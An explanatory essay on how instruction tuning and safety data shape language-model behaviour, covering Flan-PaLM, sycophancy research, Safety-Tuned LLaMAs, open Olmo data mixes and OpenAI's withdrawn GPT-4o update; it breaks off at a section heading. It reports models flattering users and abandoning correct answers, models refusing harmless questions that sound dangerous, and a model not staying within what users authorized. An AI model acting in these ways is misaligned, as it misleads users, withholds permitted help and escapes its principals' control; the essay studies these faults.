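While OpenAI and Anthropic paid people to compare answers, Google kept expanding FLAN's approach of rewriting existing language datasets as instructions. The resulting model, Flan-PaLM, was trained without RLHF, so it is a good test of how much work aimed at making a model useful can improve its conduct by itself. Researchers later found that this training also worsened the models' conduct in one way, as they became more likely to agree with whatever the user believed.

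### From 62 datasets to about 1,800 tasks

Hyung Won Chung and colleagues presented Flan-PaLM in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* in October 2022. Wei and Tay (2022) summarize the changes since FLAN in *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute*. The largest model had 540 billion parameters, up from 137 billion, and the training covered more than 1,800 tasks. Some prompts included worked examples, and others gave only an instruction. Some target answers included step-by-step reasoning, called chain of thought. Instruction tuning the largest model took 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain it.

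The tasks are less varied than their number suggests. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, estimate that 1,556 of the 1,836 tasks came from one source, an expanded version of Natural Instructions. Google gave that source only about a quarter of the weight in training. The team tested each source by leaving it out of an equally weighted mixture and training a 3-billion-parameter model on the rest. Without the expanded Natural Instructions, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 47.3 to 46.8. Without the data from T0's collection, it fell to 44.7. So the templates that BigScience's volunteers wrote were more useful to Google than a source with far more tasks.

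Google also borrowed an idea from OpenAI's alignment team. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on a mix of prompts with and without worked examples, a decision Longpre and colleagues call underappreciated. They expected a trade-off between the two kinds, but including examples in just 10% of the prompts raised scores on prompts without examples by more than two points. By this time academic and alignment researchers were using each other's data and methods, so the origin claim is hard to apply to anything after InstructGPT.

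### Benchmark gains

Flan-PaLM scored 75.2% on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, according to The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions*. Wei and Tay report that Flan-U-PaLM improved on untuned PaLM by 10% across four groups of difficult tests. Flan-U-PaLM also had some extra pretraining, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to instruction tuning.

Experiments on Flan-T5, a smaller model family that Google released publicly, separate the causes better. Longpre and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on different data and got these results.

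| Training data | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, with examples | Reasoning tasks, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 2022 collection | 50.3 | 52.4 | 35.8 |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 47.5 | 46.9 | 28.8 |
| Without reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 | 32.2 |
| Without balancing the sources | 45.4 | 45.8 | 32.3 |
| Without prompts containing examples | 47.3 | 38.7 | 38.9 |
| 2021 FLAN data | 41.4 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
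| T0's collection, expanded | 46.1 | 34.1 | 25.6 |

Reversed tasks, such as writing a question to fit an answer, mattered most for MMLU prompts without examples. In the last column, the model did better on reasoning when its training prompts contained no examples, which doesn't quite fit the team's claim that mixing prompt types helps in every setting.

Adding more tasks eventually brought only small gains. The Decoder reports a large jump between untuned models and those trained on 282 tasks, but little difference between 282 and 1,836. In the T5 experiments, MMLU scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so each doubling added about the same amount. These findings are compatible because going from 282 tasks to 1,836 is less than three doublings.

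The aim was still to improve performance on tasks. Longpre and colleagues recommended Flan-T5 as a cheaper starting point for training specialist models, and released their data because companies were keeping so much of theirs private. Hugging Face's *Model Card for FLAN-T5 large* tells readers who know T5 that Flan-T5 is "just better at everything."

### Conduct without human feedback

Google also had people compare answers to open-ended requests that called for creativity, reasoning from context or complex reasoning. They rated Flan-PaLM's answers as more usable than untuned PaLM's nearly 80% of the time, The Decoder reports. Tuning on existing language datasets, with some dialogue and reasoning data added, was enough to produce this preference without any training on ratings like these.

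But untuned PaLM is easy to beat. Wei and Tay note that untuned models sometimes repeat the input or ignore the instruction. In OpenAI's earlier comparison, a model trained on the 2021 FLAN data had done worse than one trained on the company's own demonstrations. So the 80% figure is good evidence that Flan-PaLM was more helpful than its base model, but it doesn't show whether this kind of data could replace demonstrations and ratings, which Longpre and colleagues called an open question. They had left out human feedback partly because little of it was public, and partly because instruction tuning alone already looked promising, both in people's ratings of open-ended answers and on traditional language tasks.

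The evidence that instruction tuning reduces harm is much weaker. Longpre and colleagues call it "an encouraging remedy" for bias and cite the Flan-PaLM results, but give no figures and ask for more investigation. They describe toxic output as a known problem of untuned models but don't measure how much the Flan data reduced it.

*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) compares four base models from the Gemma and Llama families with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. All four produced toxic text less often after tuning, but their developers had also worked specifically on reducing toxicity, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Flan-PaLM supports the claim that instruction tuning contributed to helpfulness, but the case that it made models much less harmful is still weak.

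### Repeating the user's opinions

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) measured it in PaLM and Flan-PaLM. The first author is Jerry Wei, not the Jason Wei who led the FLAN paper.

Their opinion test used three sets of questions that alignment researchers at Anthropic had assembled. The questions cover politics, philosophy, and disputes among language researchers, and have no agreed answers. Each prompt starts with a short description of the user that reveals the user's view, then asks the model to choose an answer. The score is the share of answers that match that view, over 1,000 prompts per set. When the team removed the description, the models did not strongly favor the matching answers, so a score well above chance is due to the description.

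Instruction tuning increased agreement with the user at every model size. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often than its base model, averaged over the three sets. The figure is presumably in percentage points, since the test scores are shares of answers. Agreement also increased with size in the base models, by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion.

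Jerry Wei and colleagues suggest that the instruction data may not teach a model to distinguish a user's opinions from their instructions. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible. A model learns from these tasks to produce the answer the prompt calls for, and presumably few of the tasks include an opinion it should disregard. If the explanation is right, sycophancy is partly a side effect of the same training that made Flan-PaLM useful.

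### Agreeing with false sums

To test whether a model will abandon something it knows, which opinion questions can't show, the team wrote 2,500 false statements about addition, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. They made each one by adding two numbers between 1 and 50 and multiplying the sum by a random factor between 100,000 and a million. They then asked the model whether it agreed.

When the prompt contained no opinion, every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest correctly disagreed with the statement close to 100% of the time. The team then added an introduction from a user named John Doe, who said he was a professor of mathematics and agreed with the statement. With this introduction, all the models tended to change their answer and agree with him.

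This is hard to explain as reasonable deference to an expert, because the sums are wrong even if a mathematician endorses them. But the published results for this test cover only Flan-PaLM, not untuned PaLM, so they show that instruction-tuned models can abandon a correct answer to match the user, but not that instruction tuning caused it. The opinion test is better evidence on the cause.

In preliminary tests, ChatGPT and Google's Bard did not show significant sycophancy. The researchers thought the products' extra training data or hidden prompts might explain this. Commercial development may therefore have reduced the problem for a time, although OpenAI later withdrew a version of GPT-4o for being too sycophantic.

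### A repair made from old datasets

To reduce sycophancy, the team used the same kind of material that had gone into FLAN, turning rows from 17 public datasets into true or false claims. For example, a row that labels "this movie is great" as positive becomes either the true claim that the sentence expresses positive sentiment or the false claim that it doesn't. They then added an invented user who agrees or disagrees with the claim at random. The correct answer depends only on the claim, so a model can't learn to succeed by copying the user.

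The team first asked each model about the claims without the user's opinion, and removed the claims it got wrong. If a model can't already identify whether a claim is true, training it to agree with some users and disagree with others may only teach it to answer at random. The team then mixed five parts of the new data with one part of ordinary instruction data and trained each model for 1,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

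On the opinion test, agreement with the user fell by 4.7% to 10.0%, depending on the model. The smallest model's agreement fell by 8.8%, about a third of the 26.0% that instruction tuning had added. On the addition test, the larger models now almost always disagreed with the false sums, whatever the user believed. Scores on MMLU and another set of difficult tasks barely changed, so the alignment tax was close to zero.

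The smallest model, however, began agreeing with every false sum. The researchers suspected that it had often guessed whether the training claims were true, which would have made the filtering useless. They didn't test whether the repaired models still agreed with correct sums, because the models couldn't reliably recognize those even before the repair. So a model that had only learned to disagree would have passed the addition test, although the training data contained both true and false claims.

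The repair took few resources and used public data, but benchmarks for usefulness would not have shown that it was needed. Alignment researchers first had to define the fault and write a test for it. This counts against the incentive claim, even though a company paid for the work.

### Firmness and push

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) asked which stage of training produces sycophancy. They tested 13 saved versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. Some families include versions saved after SFT and after preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers.

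The team gave each model multiple-choice questions, then repeated each one with a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" in front. Most earlier studies had counted how often the answer changed. Yao and colleagues argue that this count mixes how much the suggestion affects the model with how strongly it favored its original answer.

They separated the two using the model's probabilities. Write $a$ for the model's own answer and $x$ for the answer that the user suggests. The model's firmness is its lead before any suggestion, where $p_0$ is its probability for each option:

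$$\text{firmness} = \log p_0(a) - \log p_0(x).$$

The push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes, where $p_s$ is the probability after the suggestion:

$$\text{push} = \text{firmness} - \big[\log p_s(a) - \log p_s(x)\big].$$

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and the suggested one 0.20. Its firmness is log 3, or about 1.10. A released model gives the same two answers 0.96 and 0.01, so its firmness is log 96, or about 4.56. If the suggestion has a push of 2 on both models, the base model's lead falls to −0.90, so the suggested answer is now about two and a half times as likely as its own. The released model still has a lead of 2.56 and keeps its answer. If we only counted changed answers, the released model would seem more resistant, even though the suggestion affected both models equally.

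This happened in the real models, where post-training multiplied the typical lead by about two to twenty, depending on the family and dataset, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points. The firmer models changed their answers less often after a suggestion in the prompt, but the suggestion did not necessarily affect them less. Firmness also makes a model less likely to change a wrong answer when a user tries to correct it.

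### Deference in the prompt, and giving way in conversation

Base models already gave more weight to some sources than to others. For example, a claim from a professor influenced them more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time." Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons in each base model and its released descendant, across four datasets. The difference went the same way in both models in 196 of 200 cases. They conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.

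That conclusion needs qualifying, because just mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B," had between half and all the effect of the professor's statement. In base models, the user's opinion or the professor's added only about one unit of push beyond that of a mention. In the released versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, this rose to between two and four units, while in the Llama family it stayed about the same. So the tendency comes from pretraining, but post-training can make it much stronger.

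The result was different in conversation, when the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that the team could test mostly kept their answers, and almost always did when they had been firm. Every post-trained model abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did when the two had been about equally firm. Even on the 20% of questions where they had been firmest, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their correct answers.

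This change appeared as early as SFT. In the Tülu-3 family, the SFT version gave in to the user most, and preference optimization reduced this tendency. In OLMo-2, the tendency increased at every stage. Preference training can amplify sycophancy, but it can't be the only source if a model already gives in before that training.

Models switched even more often when the user named an alternative. When the user replied "I think the answer is B" after the model had answered, post-trained models switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Most switched almost as often when their answers had been firm. The released Qwen2.5 was an exception, and on its firmest answers it switched less often than its base model did. The difference between base and post-trained models was also less clear here, because the Llama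 base model switched about half the time regardless of firmness.

A base model may keep its answer under a plain objection because repeating its earlier letter is a likely continuation of the text, rather than because it has good judgement. A good assistant would keep its answer when the user offers no reason and reconsider when the user offers a good one, but this experiment didn't test how models respond to reasons. It also used only the first letter of each answer and included only one user reply, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

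### What remains in dispute

Yao and colleagues think that earlier studies disagreed partly because some measured deference to a claim in the prompt and others measured giving way in conversation. How firmly a model holds its answer may also help explain why Flan-PaLM repeated users' opinions more after tuning, while the 2026 models changed factual answers less after a suggestion in the prompt. On an opinion question, a model may barely prefer one answer to another, so even a small push decides which it gives. But Yao and colleagues used only questions with a correct answer, so they didn't test this directly.

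Other disagreements are harder to explain this way. The writer nostalgebraist reported running one of the opinion tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and finding little or no sycophancy, whereas Jerry Wei and colleagues found it in the larger base versions of PaLM. Both measured agreement with an opinion in the prompt, so the difference may lie in the models' pretraining. Genadi and colleagues found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time in response to a plain objection, far more often than most of the base models in the 2026 study. Blank and colleagues found that giving way increases mainly during preference training, but in the Tülu-3 results it fell at that stage.

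Researchers even describe one of the original results differently. Jerry Wei and colleagues write in one place that Anthropic's 2022 study found that RLHF increased sycophancy, and in another that RLHF didn't reduce it and sometimes increased it. Yao and colleagues write that RLHF neither added nor removed sycophancy.

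## Open models: what instruction data supply and what safety data add

Companies that sell assistants rarely publish their training data. Some open models come with all of theirs, so anyone can count the language tasks, conversations and refusals it contains. Researchers can also change one part of the data and retrain the model. Such models provide the most direct evidence available on the contribution claim, but closed assistants generated much of the data that open models learn from, which complicates that evidence.

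### Instruction data written by language models

Builders of instruction data had mostly rewritten old datasets or paid people to write new examples. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2023) gave most of this work to GPT-3. The team wrote 175 tasks by hand, listed a few of them in a prompt, and had GPT-3 add new ones. GPT-3 then produced an input and an answer for each new task. The team discarded tasks that closely resembled existing ones, added the rest to the pool, and repeated the process.

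Base models tend to continue lists, which had ruined GPT-3's response to the moon-landing prompt but was what the team needed here. *INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) lists the resulting dataset as 82,000 examples covering 52,000 tasks. Training GPT-3 on its own output made it much better at following instructions, which is hard to explain unless it already had most of the necessary ability. Two members of the team, Mishra and Khashabi, had worked on Natural Instructions, so this method also came out of academic language research.

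Stanford's Alpaca (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used nearly the same procedure with a different source of answers. The team spent less than $500 to generate 52,000 examples with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. They then fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA on these examples. Alpaca's good behavior therefore came partly from OpenAI's post-training, which relied on people paid to write and compare answers.

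A model trained this way learns only the behavior that its prompts elicit from the model it imitates. Most of Alpaca's prompts were ordinary tasks, so text-davinci-003 had little reason to refuse. Vicuna, another model built on LLaMA, was trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users shared. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) note that Vicuna declines to explain how to kill someone, and they attribute this to the refusals in those conversations. ChatGPT may also have been more cautious than text-davinci-003, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference between Alpaca and Vicuna.

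### How few examples are enough

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a project led from Meta, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples, without RLHF. The team took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote the other 250. People rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Training a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve its answers.

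Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. OpenAI and the Berkeley group had explained their own results similarly. Avia Efrat, a co-author of LIMA, had earlier found that GPT-2 could barely follow instructions.

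Chia and colleagues' tests give the hypothesis some support. The table shows each tuned model's score, with the change from its base model in brackets. OPT-IML's data, like Flan's, are mostly existing language datasets rewritten as instructions.

| Base model and instruction data | Exam questions (MMLU) | Counting and comparing facts (DROP) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 30 billion, Alpaca data | 58.4 (+0.6) | 45.1 (−0.3) | 18.9 (+4.9) |
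| OPT, 30 billion, OPT-IML data | 38.6 (+11.3) | 47.5 (+28.0) | 9.1 (+7.9) |
| T5, 11 billion, Flan data | 54.5 (+29.3) | 67.2 (+49.7) | 0.0 (0.0) |

The Alpaca data hardly changed LLaMA's exam score, as the hypothesis predicts. The Flan data seem to have raised T5's scores far more. But untuned T5 scored about 25 on MMLU, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so it may have had knowledge that it couldn't express in the test's format. The Flan collection also contains training examples for DROP, so T5's gain on DROP was not on a held-out task.

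Even if the hypothesis is right, someone has to choose the style. A base model can continue a text as a helpful expert, a polite person declining a request, or an accomplice. LIMA's 1,000 good examples were enough to make the model helpful, but not to make it reliably refuse malicious requests. Only 13 of the examples related to safety. When tested on 30 sensitive prompts, the model responded safely to 80% of them, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

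### Safety-Tuned LLaMAs: adding refusals to Alpaca's data

Bianchi and colleagues measured the effect of adding a given number of safety examples to the training data. They were worried about open models that developers had trained only to be helpful. Tatsunori Hashimoto, a co-author, had also worked on Alpaca.

They started with 20,000 randomly chosen instructions from a cleaned version of the Alpaca data. For the safety examples, they took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's published red-team attacks and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo write safe responses, mostly refusals, which they checked by hand. They also had GPT-3.5-turbo turn each question into an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request to write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house.

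The team then fine-tuned LLaMA with 7 billion parameters on the 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. They repeated this with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and with Falcon, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and found similar patterns. They tested the models on seven sets of prompts:

| Test set | Prompts | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
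| I-MaliciousInstructions | 100 | Requests for harmful help, such as ways to make money illegally |
| I-CoNa | 178 | Instructions to produce hateful statements |
| I-Controversial | 40 | Instructions to defend claims on subjects such as vaccination and immigration |
| I-PhysicalSafety | 100 | Instructions to justify dangerous acts, with matching safe versions |
| Q-Harm | 100 | Questions from Anthropic's harmlessness data |
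| XSTest | 50 | Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo |
| I-Alpaca | 50 | Ordinary instructions kept out of training |

Without safety examples, the model gave an unsafe response to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Alpaca's data had reproduced OpenAI's helpful manner but not much of its caution. Harmfulness scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. Five hundred examples made up 2.4% of the training data.

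Bianchi and colleagues measured harmfulness with a model trained on people's ratings of red-team conversations and with OpenAI's moderation tool. The first often rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful, because it was trained only on red-team conversations. The second comes from the same company as the refusals the models were trained to imitate, which the researchers acknowledge could bias the result. But the two measures agreed, and a blind comparison of responses by two of the researchers supported the same conclusion.

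The extra refusals had almost no effect on standard tests. BoolQ and OpenBookQA test question answering, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. The last column shows how often ChatGPT judged the model's answer better than one from text-davinci-003.

| Safety examples added | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | Preferred to text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17% |
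| 100 | 76.88 | 34.2 | 79.65 | 31.17% |
| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17% |
| 1,000 | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83% |
| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00% |

These tests missed a drawback of the safety data. With 2,000 safety examples, the model treated more than half of the 50 harmless XSTest questions as dangerous. Ordinary benchmarks seldom include harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds, so a model can become annoyingly overcautious without scoring lower. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few such questions. Anthropic's early assistant had overreacted in a similar way.

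Two further experiments suggest that the models learned something rather shallow. In the first, models trained on the red-team questions in their original form complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the questions rewritten as instructions. In the second, even the model trained without safety data gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it would write an argument for such a claim when told to. A test of stated opinions would therefore have made that model look much safer than it was.

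Some kinds of safety data work better than others. Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons include many evasive replies, and Anthropic advises against training a dialogue model directly on this data. MPT-7b-chat, another open chat model, was trained on it anyway, and often answered malicious instructions by saying that it didn't understand the question. Its average harmfulness score was 1.65, compared with 1.22 for the LLaMA model trained with 500 safety examples, although the two also had different base models.

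Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests, not attempts to trick the model, and they expected skilled attackers to get past the refusals. Later tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tests whether safety training survives further tuning on 10,000 examples with no safety content.

The experiment counts against the idea that instruction tuning makes a model harmless, but it supports the incentive claim less than the low cost of the fix might suggest. A few hundred safety examples are cheap enough that even a company with a weak commercial motive could pay for them. Yet the developers of several popular open models left them out because they were aiming for helpfulness and measuring it. Bianchi and colleagues, who fixed the problem, thanked Stanford's grant programs, the European Research Council and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds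 AI safety research. Companies still supplied important parts of the fix: the attacks came from Anthropic and the refusals from an OpenAI product.

### What goes into a published recipe

Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first open chat models to get extensive safety training. The team found that much of the third-party instruction data lacked variety and quality, and got better results from 27,540 examples written by paid annotators. They also collected more than a million human comparisons and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. As Bianchi and colleagues summarize Meta's findings, adding safety data barely reduced helpfulness as long as there was enough helpfulness data. Meta released the model but not the data, so outsiders can't check the mix.

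The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its training data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete recipe for post-training, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) extends it. The table shows the number of examples in each mix. "Conversations" covers WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote.

| Training stage | All examples | Flan collection | Conversations | Safety sets |
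|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, SFT | 27,540 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Tülu 3, SFT | 939,344 | 89,982 (9.6%) | 107,132 (11.4%) | 110,983 (11.8%) |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT | 2,152,112 | 89,981 (4.2%) | 309,538 (14.4%) | 110,295 (5.1%) |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, preference optimization | 259,922 | 16,120 (6.2%) | 30,741 (11.8%) | 26,671 (10.3%) |

Olmo 3 Instruct starts from a version that has already had SFT on step-by-step reasoning, and these counts exclude that stage. The number of Flan and safety examples barely changed between the two SFT mixes, while Ai2 added large amounts of code, logic puzzles and tool use. Flan-type data are still used in post-training, but they make up a much smaller part of it than in 2022, when they were practically the whole method.

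The CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak datasets supply all the safety examples in both mixes. Researchers at Ai2 and their collaborators built these datasets specifically to improve how models handle requests they should decline, so the refusals of Ai2's models are not a by-product of language tasks. The profit motive doesn't explain them well either, since Ai2 describes itself as "not here to make profits."

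The share of safety data in a training set can depend on whether we count examples or tokens. In the main SFT stage described in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), safety data make up about 0.14% of tokens and code about 11%. Some of that gap is due to length, since a refusal is usually much shorter than a worked solution to a programming problem. The A.X K2 team also collected harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which the training data for the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs had lacked.

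### Changing one ingredient

Before settling on the SFT mix for Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues tried adding one data source at a time to a base mix of 100,000 examples. They ran these experiments on Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2. The table shows the average over eight tests and the separate results for five of them.

| Training data | Average | Hard reasoning (BBH) | School math (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Exact instructions (IFEval) |
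|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 29.0 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.8 | 61.7 |
| With more Flan data | 30.3 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 21.3 | 5.8 | 60.3 |
| With more WildChat data | 30.9 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 59.7 |
| With more safety data | 27.0 | 28.3 | 28.2 | 14.0 | 6.8 | 56.0 |

The Flan data helped with reasoning and math but did not improve the chat score, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. WildChat more than tripled that score. OpenAI similarly found in 2022 that labellers preferred a model trained on the company's own demonstrations to one trained on Flan data. It seems that old language datasets mainly teach skill at tasks, and that training on requests people actually make produces the answers they like.

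An earlier stage of OLMo 2's training already included Flan data, so the table probably understates what Flan contributes to a model that has never been trained on it.

The safety data lowered the average by two points. This looks worse than the result for the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, mostly because the programming score dropped. But adding examples of precise instructions lowered that score almost as much, to 14.6, so the drop may have little to do with refusals. None of the eight tests measures safety, so the table shows the losses from adding safety data but not the benefit. Tülu 3 tested the reverse by removing the safety data, and the safety score fell while most other skills stayed about the same.

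Most of Olmo 3's safety score was in place by the end of SFT, and later training made the models far more capable without making them safer on Ai2's tests. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's safety score fell from 92.1 after SFT to 89.5 at the end of post-training, while its score on a set of competition math problems rose from 74.4 to 93.4. For the 7-billion-parameter model, safety fell from 89.5 to 87.6 and math rose from 65.1 to 87.3.

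Open data also let outsiders run cleaner experiments. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tests new multilingual safety data on Olmo 3. It takes its general instruction data from Olmo 3's own SFT mix, leaving out the WildGuardMix examples and any reply that opens with a refusal. This removes most of the refusals that could obscure the effect of the new data. Researchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic could not do this with the data behind ChatGPT or Claude.

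### Instruction data before post-training

Flan makes up a small share of Olmo 3's SFT data, but Ai2 now uses far more of it earlier, in midtraining. This stage comes between pretraining and post-training, and the model continues to predict the next token on a smaller amount of carefully chosen text. Olmo 3's midtraining mix has 100 billion tokens. Flan supplies 5 billion of them, in 14.8 million documents, which is about 165 times the number of Flan examples in the SFT mix. Another 1.1 billion tokens come from Tülu 3's SFT data.

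Ettinger and colleagues tested the effect by training on an intermediate version of the mix with and without the instruction data and step-by-step reasoning, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including both raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7, and scores rose in every group of tests. The biggest gain was in math, from 43.1 to 48.7. The team removed both kinds of data together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from Flan. In smaller trials, Flan improved question answering.

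Some of Flan's apparent value may come from overlap with the tests. Its builders made it from benchmark datasets, and Ettinger and colleagues found that it was among the midtraining sources with the most test material, including whole validation sets. For DROP alone, they removed more than 60,000 training examples from sources such as Flan. Scores on some tests, including DROP, fell substantially after the cleanup. The team notes that the model may have memorized answers before the cleanup, or the cleanup may have removed useful practice at the same kind of task.

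The newest fully open release is K2-Horizon, a family of six models that the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released in September 2026. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the pretraining data already include 159 gigabytes of instruction-following and similar material, about 0.7% of the total. Midtraining adds more, along with records of AI agents carrying out tasks. For the largest model, the team used reinforcement learning in five areas: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while knowing when to abstain. None of these areas covers harmlessness, though the model's SFT data could still contain refusals.

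This makes the contribution claim harder to test. Comparing a tuned model with its base model worked for FLAN because LaMDA-PT had no instruction training. Olmo 3's base model was trained on millions of instructions, and probably on refusals too, because Tülu 3's data contain them and Ettinger and colleagues don't describe removing them. If this base model answers a question politely or declines a dangerous request, we can't attribute that to ordinary web text. The comparison would also understate the effect of instruction data, since much of that effect is already in the base model.

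### What this supports about closed assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the data behind their models, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, so we can't infer from Ai2's percentages how much Flan-type data went into ChatGPT or Claude. Both companies have customers' conversations and large budgets for human feedback, so they may need old language datasets much less than a nonprofit does. Or they may use more of them in midtraining, as Ai2 does.

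The experiments are more informative than the percentages. LLaMA and Falcon both complied with harmful requests when their data lacked refusals, and both became safer when researchers added some. Anthropic had seen the same with its helpful-only models. A commercial assistant that reliably refuses very probably learned to do so from data made for that purpose, or from the output of another model trained that way. Those data could be a tiny share of all the training data, so a developer's spending on them is a poor guide to how much they matter. However, the largest model Bianchi and colleagues trained had only 13 billion parameters. A much larger one might need fewer examples or generalize from them better.

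Open models are weaker evidence that public language research could have produced today's assistants without the companies. The blog post *Open and Shut* points out that developers used closed models to generate some of Olmo's training data. Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their SFT data with answers from GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. Olmo's predecessor got its better chat score from WildChat, a dataset of real users' requests and a commercial assistant's answers. Those answers are public, but OpenAI has not published how it trained its models to write them.

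## GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra: commercial models withdrawn or held back

Outsiders can't retrain closed models as they can Olmo, so much of the evidence about closed models comes from what a company says after something goes wrong. OpenAI has explained two such cases. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the update had made the model sycophantic. In September 2026, it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long and complex tasks, because the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorized.

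Both models had improved on some measure of usefulness. A defender of the incentive claim can argue that customers, regulators and concern for its reputation pushed OpenAI to correct the models' faults, but a critic can reply that the drive for usefulness helped cause those faults.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had been updating GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness every few months. It tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one model. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of this update, the change was meant to make the default personality "more intuitive and effective".

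OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. It explains that GPT-4o learned from several reward signals, whereas InstructGPT had a single reward model. These signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

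A signal that is harmless at a low weight can become harmful at a higher one. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a frank one on the primary signal, but 2 points more on user feedback. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user feedback 0.2, the flattering answer loses by 0.4 points. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, it wins by 0.2, and training starts to favor flattery. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

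### Why OpenAI released it

The offline tests, which cover skills such as math and coding as well as chat and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. But this kind of trial counts thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so it partly measured what the new signal had trained the model to get.

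Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its rules discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Yet none of its pre-release checks tested for sycophancy, although researchers at Anthropic and Google had published such tests years earlier. The safety checks that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users.

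OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users had found the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas, and that AI experts and former executives had joined the criticism. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

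### How preference training amplifies agreement

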